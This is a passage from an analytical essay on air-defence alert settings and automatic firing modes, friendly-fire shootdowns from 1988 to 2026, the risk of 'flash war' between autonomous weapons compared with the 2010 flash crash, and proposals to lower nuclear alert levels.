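| Alert state | Varies by unit | How many crew are on duty, whether radars are transmitting and how soon the unit can fire |
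| Air defence warning | White, yellow, red | Whether commanders think an attack is improbable, probable or imminent |
| Weapons control status | Hold, tight, free | What the unit may shoot |
| Mode of control | Centralised, decentralised, autonomous | Whether a higher headquarters has to approve each shot |
| Operating mode | Manual, semi-automatic, automatic | Whether a person has to act to fire the weapon or to stop it |

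Suppose an aircraft does not answer an electronic request to identify itself. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire at it only in self-defence or on a higher commander's order. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, the crew may also fire if it has grounds to identify the aircraft as hostile. Under "weapons free", the crew may fire because nobody has identified the aircraft as friendly. Moving from tight to free therefore reverses the burden of proof. The difference can be smaller in practice, since the manual gives a missing identification code as one possible reason for declaring an aircraft hostile. The right of self-defence applies under every status, so weapons hold does not protect an aircraft that a crew mistakes for an attacker.

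The operating mode determines whether the weapon fires if the crew does nothing. In semi-automatic mode, the weapon recommends a target and waits for approval, so it does not fire if the operator is still unsure when time runs out. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator intervenes. If the software fires three seconds after classifying a target, an operator who needs five seconds to spot an error is too late to stop it.

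In the Army manual, "autonomous" describes a unit that has lost contact with its headquarters, leaving its commander to decide when to fire. The weapon itself may be in any operating mode.

Commanders can adjust these settings separately, but raising the alert tends to loosen several of them at once. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025) advises commanders to delegate air defence authority to the lowest practical level, and notes that control of the warning level and weapons status can be delegated to tactical units.

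### Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx

Patriot, the US Army's main long-range air defence weapon, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, called it one of the first American weapons to use "lethal autonomy" in combat. The crew can give an "engage hold" order to stop Patriot from automatically engaging a particular target, but must do so before the missile launches.

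Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, offers finer control. Its crews write rules, known as doctrine statements, that select targets by a combination of features such as speed, height, direction and identification code. When a target fits a rule, Aegis can alert the crew, prepare an engagement for approval, or fire unless somebody stops it, depending on the mode. A captain can therefore restrict automatic fire to fast, low objects coming from one direction.

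Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at a range of about a mile. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires by itself, which leaves a person only seconds to intervene. In February 1991 the frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in an automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the strips, and several rounds struck the battleship but killed nobody.

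### Why warnings for forces overseas are less certain

American missile warning has a similar choice of settings. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed describes a rule of "assured" warning for forces in a theatre of war, such as the Gulf or Korea. This rule prioritises the fastest possible report over an unambiguous one and accepts "the increased likelihood of false event reports".

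The first station to detect a launch opens a conference call and tells the forces at risk where the missile came from. If local plans require it, the station also tells them which areas are in danger. The Missile Warning Center then determines whether the report is real. If it is false, the station sends a cancellation. In peacetime an operator must take two actions to release a report, such as pressing the button twice, but a site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis. The second action protects against an accidental press but not a faulty sensor, so removing it probably adds little danger.

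A missile with a range of 300 kilometres may land within five minutes, so troops who wait for confirmation may not reach a shelter in time. If the report is false, they lose some time and, if this happens often, some of their trust in the next report. For strategic warning, where a false report could start a nuclear war, the instruction instead requires an unambiguous report, even if it takes somewhat longer.

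However, the two systems share satellites and some ground stations, so one fault could affect both. Theatre warnings can also go straight into the data network that weapons crews use. A warning good enough to send people to a shelter may not be good enough to justify firing, but it can make a crew expect a missile.

### Seven cases of mistaken identity

| Case | State of alert | Who or what fired | Time to decide | Deaths |
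|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, July 1988 | Cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats | Crew, on the captain's order | Under 4 minutes | 290 |
| British Tornado, March 2003 | First days of the Iraq war | Patriot crew | About 1 minute | 2 |
| US Navy F/A-18, April 2003 | Iraq war | Patriot, reportedly in automatic mode | Unclear | 1 |
| Ukraine International 752, January 2020 | Iran expecting an American attack | Missile operator | 10 seconds, according to an Iranian general | 176 |
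| US Navy F/A-18, December 2024 | Red Sea fighting with the Houthis | Cruiser's crew | Minutes | 0 |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, December 2024 | Ukrainian drones near Grozny | Russian air defences | Unclear | 38 |
| Three US F-15Es, March 2026 | Iranian attacks on Kuwait | Reportedly a Kuwaiti fighter pilot | Unclear | 0 |

*Official findings where they are public; "reportedly" marks accounts that officials have not confirmed.*

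### Airliners shot down by human decision

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Iranian Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the ship's data tapes that Aegis had correctly tracked an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian code. But crew members told Captain Will Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator reported a military code, possibly because his equipment was still picking up another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, which had both civilian and military traffic.

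Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time his ship was turning hard in a gun battle, and the airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday. Fogarty concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what their screens showed. The captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, which was not in the gun battle, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

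The tracking was right, but the display contributed to the error. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read changing numbers from a small display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty's findings support improving such displays, but they do not show that a machine chose the wrong target. A machine with a sensible rule about climbing aircraft might not have fired.

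Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iran's air defences were on high alert for a counter-attack, but the government had not closed the airspace to airliners. A Revolutionary Guard crew fired two short-range Tor missiles at the Boeing 737 minutes after take-off.

Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it properly, which put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore seemed to be approaching the city. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required permission. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile and had ten seconds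 to decide.

A Canadian government team, which had access to intelligence but not to the crew, found no evidence that senior officials had ordered the shot. It blamed the operator's assumptions and the officials who had left the airspace open. The machine gave a false bearing only because people had set it up wrongly. The rule requiring approval would have prevented the shot if the operator had followed it. Closing the airspace would have protected the passengers even if the crew had made all of these mistakes.

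### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Software played a larger part in the deaths of three allied airmen in Iraq. On the night of 22 March 2003, the Patriot system classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed their own battery was the target and fired in self-defence. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, listed several causes: the Tornado's identification equipment had failed, Patriot's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and the rules of engagement were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that met those criteria.

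FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was operating autonomously in the Army's sense, without its full communications equipment. Its crew therefore had fewer ways to check the target with others. The Tornado's crew probably did not know that their identification equipment had a fault, since it seemed to be working.

A person approved this shot, but that gave little protection because the crew's main evidence was the Patriot classification they were supposed to be checking. According to the ministry's accident summary, posted on a pilots' forum as *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, the crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to engage early and trust Patriot, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it. The American investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet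 Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found no negligence by the crew, who had followed their procedures.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. In the usual account, officers ordered the launchers to be made ready as a precaution, without realising that the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired once they were ready. If that is right, a step meant only to raise readiness also removed the last barrier to a launch. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), instead says the death followed human approval to fire.

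Commanders can let a defence fire automatically at ballistic missiles while requiring approval for aircraft. This is sensible because ballistic missiles follow a distinctive path and shooting one down does not risk killing a friendly pilot, but it works only if the software classifies targets correctly. In both fatal cases, Patriot had classified an aircraft as a missile, so the stricter rules for aircraft did not apply.

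The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 percent of Patriot's engagements in the war were friendly-fire incidents and called the rate unacceptable. Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, according to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*. Two mistakes among 11 engagements would give the laboratory's figure. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the chance of Patriot shooting down an aircraft on any one sortie was tiny, but Patriot engaged so few missiles that two errors made up nearly a fifth of its engagements.

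According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that its crews should have had more say in choosing targets. More say helps only if crews know enough to disagree with the software, and about ten years after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements.

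### Cases since 2024

On 22 December 2024, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, defending against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea, mistook two American F/A-18s for cruise missiles. They shot down one jet and narrowly missed the other. Both airmen in the first jet ejected safely. Seck (2025) reported in *Five minutes of chaos* that Navy investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

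Three days later, a missile exploded beside an Azerbaijan Airlines plane approaching Grozny in southern Russia. The damaged plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air defences, which were responding to Ukrainian drones, had fired the missiles that damaged the plane. Russia has not published enough to show whether software, an operator or both misidentified it.

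At the start of March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait in an incident that may not have involved automated defences. All six crew members survived. US Central Command first blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested missiles fired from the ground. Unnamed sources later told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired all three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). Central Command would not confirm this. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) cites Congressional Research Service figures that count the jets as friendly-fire losses.

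An Iranian drone had just killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, and the Kuwaiti forces were tense. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* adds that the sky was crowded with aircraft, missiles and drones, and that investigators were checking whether the F-15s' identification equipment had worked and whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' routes. If a pilot did fire the missiles, the same conditions that preceded the Patriot shootdowns led to a similar mistake with no automatic mode involved.

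A raised alert is the only factor common to all seven cases. It shortens the time crews think they have and, as with nuclear warnings, makes weak evidence such as a missing code or a wrong bearing more convincing. Its presence in every case does not make it the sole cause, because crews on high alert correctly identify thousands of aircraft, and defences that are not expecting an attack rarely fire at anything.

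### Why crews use automatic modes

A defence that waits for approval can also lead to deaths. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS *Gravely*, or five or six seconds away at a typical speed for such a missile, before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it.

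The strongest reason for automatic fire is a saturation attack, in which an enemy sends more missiles than the defenders can handle one at a time. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only six in that time. According to the U.S. Army manual, engagements with rockets and small drones cannot wait for authorisation from higher headquarters. American policy on autonomous weapons also makes an exception for supervised defences of this kind.

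Automatic fire is easiest to justify when few friendly aircraft are flying and an enemy missile that gets through would probably kill people. Iraq in 2003 was nearly the opposite, with nine enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. A captain can switch modes as conditions change, but must recognise the change in time.

Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield for the United States, would extend this problem to ICBMs. The plan includes interceptors in orbit that would hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. To reach the missile in time, an interceptor has to be nearby when it takes off. Because satellites keep moving around the Earth, the shield would need many interceptors to have one in the right place. The US Space Force began awarding contracts for prototypes in late 2025.

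Time spent on approval increases the number of interceptors needed. Suppose a missile's engines burn for four minutes and satellites take one minute to detect it, leaving three minutes for the interceptor's flight. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, the interceptor can travel only five-sixths as far. It can then cover only about 69 percent of the original area, so the shield would need roughly 44 percent more interceptors. Against solid-fuelled missiles that burn for only about three minutes, the same delay would require about 78 percent more. These figures come from simple geometry rather than official estimates, but they show why designers would want to shorten or remove the approval step.

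The government could keep people in control by having them switch on automatic fire only in a crisis, or only over certain launch sites. They would then be approving fire at a category of launches without seeing the one that triggers the shot. A rocket carrying a satellite also burns its engines for several minutes, and in the first minute the interceptors might not be able to tell it from a missile. Shooting it down by mistake would be far less dangerous than retaliating after a false warning of nuclear attack. But if the crisis was already serious, Russia or China might take the interception of one of its rockets for the start of an attack.

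## Whether opposing autonomous weapons could escalate on their own

In the air-defence accidents of recent decades, crews or software misidentified aircraft that did not shoot back. If both sides had set their weapons to fire automatically, the first mistake might have drawn return fire before anyone could explain it. Such a rapid escalation, in which opposing automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, is called a flash war. No flash war is publicly known to have happened, so concern about one rests mostly on wargames and an analogy with the stock market.

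In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre compares autonomous weapons to automated stock trading. People cannot intervene in trades that take milliseconds, and he asks whether autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict too quickly for people to stop it. Armed forces might build such weapons even if they saw the danger, because each would have to speed up to keep pace with its rivals. According to a 2018 article in Foreign Policy, regulators can take a stock offline when its price moves too quickly, but "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

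The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made a similar argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They imagined two swarms of autonomous weapons operating close together in a crisis. Each would have to react immediately to signs of an attack or risk destruction, so an exchange of fire could start if one swarm misclassified a glint of sunlight as a missile's flame. Rivals would not test their software against each other's, so nobody could know how the two swarms would interact.

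### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent in five minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the official joint report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traces the fall to the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the share prices of 500 large American companies.

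| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up, and the price falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 percent |
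| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then rises |
| About 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When the high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster even though few other buyers were left. Gensler (2010), who chaired the futures regulator, told the Senate in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler* that the order had stayed "on auto-pilot". The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took the price into account.

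The program helped push down a fragile market, but it was not the only cause. Investors were already selling because of the European debt crisis, and by 2:45 the program accounted for less than half of the net selling by long-term investors. After the pause, it kept selling under the same rule for several minutes, but did little harm once buyers had returned and prices were rising.

The five-second trading pause was automatic, and no person could have reacted in time to order it. According to Gensler, it coincided with the E-Mini's lowest price. This is good evidence that the pause stopped the fall, but a single case cannot rule out that buyers would have come back anyway.

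Pauses by individual firms had the opposite effect on some shares. Many firms had set their trading programs to stop if prices moved too far. When these programs stopped, buyers disappeared, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchange's pause helped because it applied to everyone in that market at once. A country that paused its weapons in a battle could not be sure that its enemy would do the same. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that unless there is a way to halt every side's systems, human involvement may only delay escalation.

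The analogy is weaker in other respects. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Markets also tend to correct themselves because low prices attract buyers, whereas an attack usually makes its victim want to respond. And a crash does not require automation. Schapiro (2010), then head of the stock market regulator, told the Senate in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* that prices had fallen further and stayed down longer in October 1987, when trading was slower and relied less on technology.

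### How a false reading can climb

A hypothetical example shows why the rule a system follows matters as much as its speed. Countries A and B each have a defence system with alert levels from 0 (normal readiness) to 4 (fires on anything suspicious). Every two seconds, each system checks the other's level. If it detects a level above 0, it sets its own level one higher than the level it detected. Only a person can lower the level. Both systems are at 0 when A's sensors wrongly report that B has gone to level 1.

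| Seconds after the false reading | Each goes one level above the other | Each matches the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0 |
| 2 | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 0 |
| 4 | A 2, B 3 | A 1, B 1 |
| 6 | A 4, B 3 | A 1, B 1 |
| 8 | A 4, B 4 | A 1, B 1 |

Under the first rule, A reaches level 4 in three updates, or six seconds. Every reading after the first is accurate, so better sensors would not stop the escalation once it had begun. If each system only matches the other, the same false reading leaves both at level 1.

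If the systems checked each other every two hours instead, the first rule would still take A to level 4, but only after six hours. That would give people time to stop the escalation, and someone would probably notice it and telephone the other side.

A country cannot guarantee safety by choosing a cautious rule. If A only matches B but B goes one level higher than A, the same false reading takes B to level 4 in 12 seconds. Even if both systems only match each other, they can escalate as errors accumulate. Each time one overestimates the other by one level, both go up a level, so four such errors would take them to the top level unless someone reset them in between.

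Designers might still program the aggressive rule because the side with the lower alert level could lose its weapons in a first strike, a problem known as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The example leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that a system would look for other evidence before responding. It shows that escalation is possible, but not how likely it is with real weapons.

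### Evidence from wargames

The most direct evidence comes from a RAND wargame, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, people and autonomous systems both made decisions in a conventional conflict, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, much as governments have used nuclear alerts. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

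RAND described the study as exploratory, and one game cannot establish how often such escalation would happen. People also decided how the imagined machines would behave, so the result depends partly on their assumptions. The finding about signalling may be more reliable, because it concerns what the human players chose to do.

Newer research has not settled the question. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that there is not yet enough evidence for an empirical assessment, particularly in the nuclear field. Payne's crisis games are little help here because their language models played national leaders and did not control weapons that had to react within seconds.

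Combat has provided little evidence about whether opposing autonomous weapons could escalate on their own. Ships have used automatic guns for decades, but the missiles they shoot at cannot raise their own alert in response. Russia and Ukraine have both used large numbers of loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it. Some can choose targets themselves. No flash war is known to have resulted, but the two countries were already fighting a full-scale war, so this is a poor test of whether such weapons could start a war.

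### What governments do when they lose a drone

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, uses the contrast to introduce "remote-controlled restraint", the idea that governments have less reason to weaken a rival's forces after losing a drone, and that their leaders are less likely to be angry enough to take risks.

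Lin-Greenberg tested this idea in games with national security professionals, which he describes in War on the Rocks. Every team faced the same crisis over a downed American aircraft, but some learned that it was a drone and others that it had a crew. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave there, reports that no team proposed retaliatory strikes for the drone, while every team retaliated for the crewed aircraft. The games are stronger evidence than the two Turkish cases because the rest of the scenario was the same. A survey experiment with military officers also supported the finding.

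In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and added that a crew would have made a big difference. But he had first ordered air strikes and cancelled them less than an hour before they were due, according to an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. The United States then carried out cyber attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. The case fits Lin-Greenberg's theory only if the theory predicts a milder response rather than none.

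The essay's main objection is that drones create a moral hazard, because leaders take greater risks when their own people are safe. In February 2018, Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then bombed the base it came from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel then struck Syrian air defences and other military sites near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. The essay plausibly argues that Iran would not have risked a crewed aircraft. However, Lin-Greenberg's theory concerns how a government responds to losing its own drone, and the heaviest strikes came after Israel lost a crewed jet.

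Lin-Greenberg accepts part of the objection. In his later book, *The Remote Revolution*, he argues that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. In MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", the series of steps from a dispute to all-out war. The overall danger depends on the relative size of the two effects. If drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one escalated, there would be 50 percent more escalations.

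Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, worry more about how often clashes would occur. They argue that replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons makes it politically easier for major powers to enter small conflicts with each other, some of which could grow into wider wars. Better technology would not solve this problem, because more capable weapons would make entering a conflict look even easier.

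Lin-Greenberg's findings are compatible with the RAND wargame, because he studied remotely operated aircraft and had people choose the response. His experiments suggest that leaders could end a clash between machines once they regained control. They are weaker evidence about the seconds before leaders regained control, when software would choose the response. A program could treat a lost drone as a minor matter or as the start of an attack, depending on how its designers wrote it.

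### Comparison with nuclear alert

Software-defined alert states have the same basic problem as nuclear alert. Both leave less time to discover a mistake, but they differ in how bad a mistake could be and in what a rival can observe.

| | Nuclear alert | Software-defined alert state |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Minutes | Often seconds |
| Destructiveness | One mistaken launch could start a nuclear war | One mistake usually costs an aircraft, a ship or its crew |
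| Visibility to the rival | Satellites may see crews loading bombers or submarines leaving port | A change of mode may leave no outward sign |
| Ease of verification | Inspectors can count missiles and check whether warheads are in storage | Inspectors would need to see secret software, which its owner could change after they left |
| Ease of reversal | Returning warheads to storage takes hours or days | Seconds, if the weapon is still in contact |
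| Shared faults | A fault in shared computers can mislead several command posts | Every weapon with the same program can make the same mistake |
| Change by remote update | Many changes require crews to move or alter equipment | One update can change a whole fleet |

The most important difference is destructiveness. A country could survive thousands of mistakes by its air defences but perhaps not one mistaken nuclear launch. A government can therefore reasonably allow a ship's gun to fire automatically and still forbid anything similar for nuclear weapons.

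A rival that cannot detect a change in a weapon's operating mode will not respond to it, so one of the ways that nuclear alerts provoke each other is absent here. But the rival may assume the worst, and a government that wants to reassure it has no visible evidence to offer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether loitering munitions have attacked without human oversight. A government that changed modes to show resolve would also struggle to prove that it had done so, as with automated nuclear threats.

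A commander can return a fleet of autonomous weapons to a safer mode in seconds, but could switch it back just as quickly. This makes the change less reassuring to an opponent than moving nuclear warheads to a distant store, which takes time to undo. Switching to the safer mode also depends on communications, which an enemy would probably try to jam once fighting had begun.

When many weapons share a fault, an accident can look like a deliberate attack. Suppose 50 patrol drones each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of mistaking a fishing boat for an attacker and firing on it. If their errors are independent, there is about a 5 percent chance that at least one will fire, and almost no chance that they all will. If they run the same program on the same sensor data, there is a 0.1 percent chance that all 50 will fire together. The second kind of accident is much rarer, but a rival would find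 it much harder to believe that nobody had ordered it.

### Why a clash might stay small

Sceptics of the flash-war argument can point out that many weapons take time to reach their targets. Software may change its alert level in a fraction of a second, but a missile flying at 300 metres a second needs more than two minutes to cover 40 kilometres. A commander could use that time to order other weapons to hold fire. There is much less time when drones patrol close to each other. Two drones 300 metres apart, each flying towards the other at 30 metres a second, would meet in five seconds. Cyber attacks and lasers involve almost no travel time.

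A swarm also carries limited ammunition, and it cannot send troops across a border or launch missiles that its software does not control. To widen the conflict, a government would normally have to commit more forces. Lin-Greenberg stresses that technology does not determine whether a crisis escalates, because leaders decide how to use it and how to react. On this view, a failure would probably lead to a short, expensive exchange of fire that both governments would have good reason to call an accident.

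This seems right for a clash in which only machines are lost. It is less reassuring if the machines kill people, since the teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargames retaliated every time the lost aircraft had a crew. Leaders could still choose how to respond after an autonomous weapon sank a destroyer, but hundreds of sailors would be dead and the leaders would have little idea of what the software had done.

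Horowitz expects people to overestimate a new technology at first, which makes them less likely to look for its errors. Later they may trust it too little. If he is right, autonomous weapons could be most dangerous soon after armed forces adopt them, before crews have learned how the weapons fail. He also thinks fear of these risks might make governments more careful about where they use AI.

### From a conventional clash to nuclear forces

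Many analysts worry most about a conventional clash that affects nuclear forces or the systems that warn of an attack on them. This danger predates autonomous weapons. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that conventional operations could damage an enemy's nuclear forces even if the attacker didn't intend to. The enemy might then fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early.

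Automated attacks on radars could add to this danger. The Israeli Harpy, one of the first loitering munitions, can find and destroy radars whose exact positions its operators do not know when they launch it. Commanders might send similar weapons against the radars that guide an enemy's air defences. If the software mistook a radar that warns of nuclear attack for one of these, the weapon could destroy part of the enemy's warning system without anyone having decided to attack it. The enemy's government would then have to judge whether the loss was an accident or the first step of a nuclear strike. If it relied on launch on warning, it would also have less evidence for judging the next alarm.

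A similar problem could arise at sea if a navy used uncrewed vehicles to follow the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles. If one attacked by mistake, or if several clashed with the vehicles protecting a submarine, the rival could conclude that its second-strike capability was under threat. As with automated retaliation, Horowitz expects governments that doubt their second-strike capability to be the most likely to take dangerous risks with AI.

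An attack on a warning system does not always lead to nuclear escalation, as Russia's restraint after the Ukrainian drone attack near Armavir showed. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. They would have had more reason to fear one if the drones had been American.

The later steps in this escalation would probably take minutes or hours, because people would still decide whether to raise the nuclear alert or launch. But autonomous weapons could start the sequence without an order, and by the time people had to decide, they could have lost some of the sensors they would need to discover the mistake.

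## Proposals to lower nuclear alert levels

De-alerting is any physical or procedural change that lengthens the time needed to launch a weapon. If missiles do not have to be launched within minutes, a president who has lost some of the sensors needed to check a warning can still wait for better evidence. Many proposals would alter missiles, warheads or submarine patrols so that nobody could launch quickly even if ordered to. Others would leave the weapons as they are and change the war plans so that a president would not have to decide before the first warhead arrived.

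### What governments have already done

The largest step toward lower alert levels came at the end of the Cold War. Brown and Lewis date it to 27 September 1991 in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. That day, President George H. W. Bush took every American bomber off day-to-day alert and stood down the missiles due for removal under the START treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, responded with similar steps about a week later.

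The bombers are still off alert, so a stand-down can last for decades. Their record is weaker evidence of how a stand-down would work in a crisis, because the United States has not faced another confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

In January 1994, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries in peacetime. American missiles are now set to land in the open ocean if someone launches them by accident. The agreement adds almost no delay to a launch because the wartime targets remain in the launch computers, and crews select them in seconds when carrying out a launch order. It also does not protect against a false warning, since a president who believed the warning would order the crews to use the real targets. Neither country can check the other's settings. Brown and Lewis think the step was worthwhile but say it guards only against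 an accidental launch, which they consider extremely unlikely.

Britain's declared policy goes further. Since 1998 its government has said that the submarine on patrol is at several days' notice to fire. But the crew could shorten that notice at sea without anyone seeing, and Kristensen and Korda still count some British warheads among those on high alert.

Clinton and Yeltsin also discussed a joint centre for exchanging data on missile launches, which might have helped Russian officers identify an event like the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. The centre would have made false warnings less likely without changing either country's alert level. It never opened, and the Obama administration had little success reviving the idea.

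### Changing the hardware

The simplest hardware proposal uses a safety switch inside each Minuteman silo. Maintenance crews would pin the switch open, cutting the missile off from outside launch signals until someone returned to close it. A government could also pile several metres of soil on the silos. Submarine crews could leave off the inverters, electronic devices that fit on the missile tubes. Technicians could remove guidance units from missiles, or take out the bottles of tritium gas that warheads need to reach their full explosive power. The most drastic option is to put the warheads in storage, as China still does with most of its own.

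| Measure | Likely time to restore | What a rival could check | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety switches pinned open | Hours for one silo, a day or more for the whole force | Nothing from outside; inspectors could look inside silos | Cheap, but crews have to visit every silo |
| Soil over the silos | Hours to days | Satellites could see the soil and the digging machines | Labour and machinery; maintenance becomes harder |
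| Inverters left off submarines | Hours if they are aboard, days if they are ashore | Almost nothing while the submarine is at sea | Little money, but slows the force best able to survive |
| Guidance units removed | Days to weeks | Inspectors could count units in storage | Transport, storage and wear from handling |
| Warheads removed | Weeks | Inspectors could count warheads; satellites might see convoys | Guarded stores, which become targets |
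| Submarines kept out of range | Days of sailing | Very little unless the navy reveals their positions | Longer voyages and less useful patrols |

*All but the last measure are from Brown and Lewis. The times are rough orders of magnitude, and the other entries are inferences from how each measure works.*

The time needed to return missiles to alert can depend as much on the number of crews as on the measure used to take them off alert. Suppose a country has opened the safety switches in 400 silos and has 40 crews, each of which needs three hours to reach a silo and close its switch. The first 40 missiles would be ready after three hours and the last after 30. If the country had stored the warheads instead, and 20 crews could each mount one a day, restoring the whole force would take 20 days. A treaty could lengthen these times by limiting the number of vehicles that carry warheads, which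 are easier to count than open switches.

Even a three-hour delay is long enough to rule out launching on warning, so a three-week delay is no better for that purpose. But a longer delay gives governments more time to negotiate before either has a large force ready, and gives inspectors or satellites more chance to notice that crews have started work.

Opening the switches in the silos would remove most of the pressure on an American president to act quickly, even if submarines stayed ready to fire. But a Russian president could still face that pressure because of American submarines close to the Russian coast.

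Some proposals would keep submarines further from their targets, which greatly reduced the risk of a mistaken launch in Barrett and colleagues' model. A stricter rule would keep them out of range. A submarine sailing at 20 knots covers nearly 900 kilometres a day, so one that stayed 2,000 kilometres out of range would need more than two days to get back within range. However, a navy could not easily prove that it was obeying either rule without showing its rival where its submarines were, and submarines survive by staying hidden.

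### The race to re-alert

The Obama administration considered reducing the alert rate of ICBMs and the number of missile submarines at sea, but decided against it. Its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of American nuclear policy, concluded that such steps could weaken crisis stability by "giving an adversary the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete".

A simple example shows how this could happen. Countries A and B each have 400 single-warhead silo missiles off alert and no other nuclear weapons. In a crisis, both start returning them to alert on the same day. A can return 100 a day and B only 50. Each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at.

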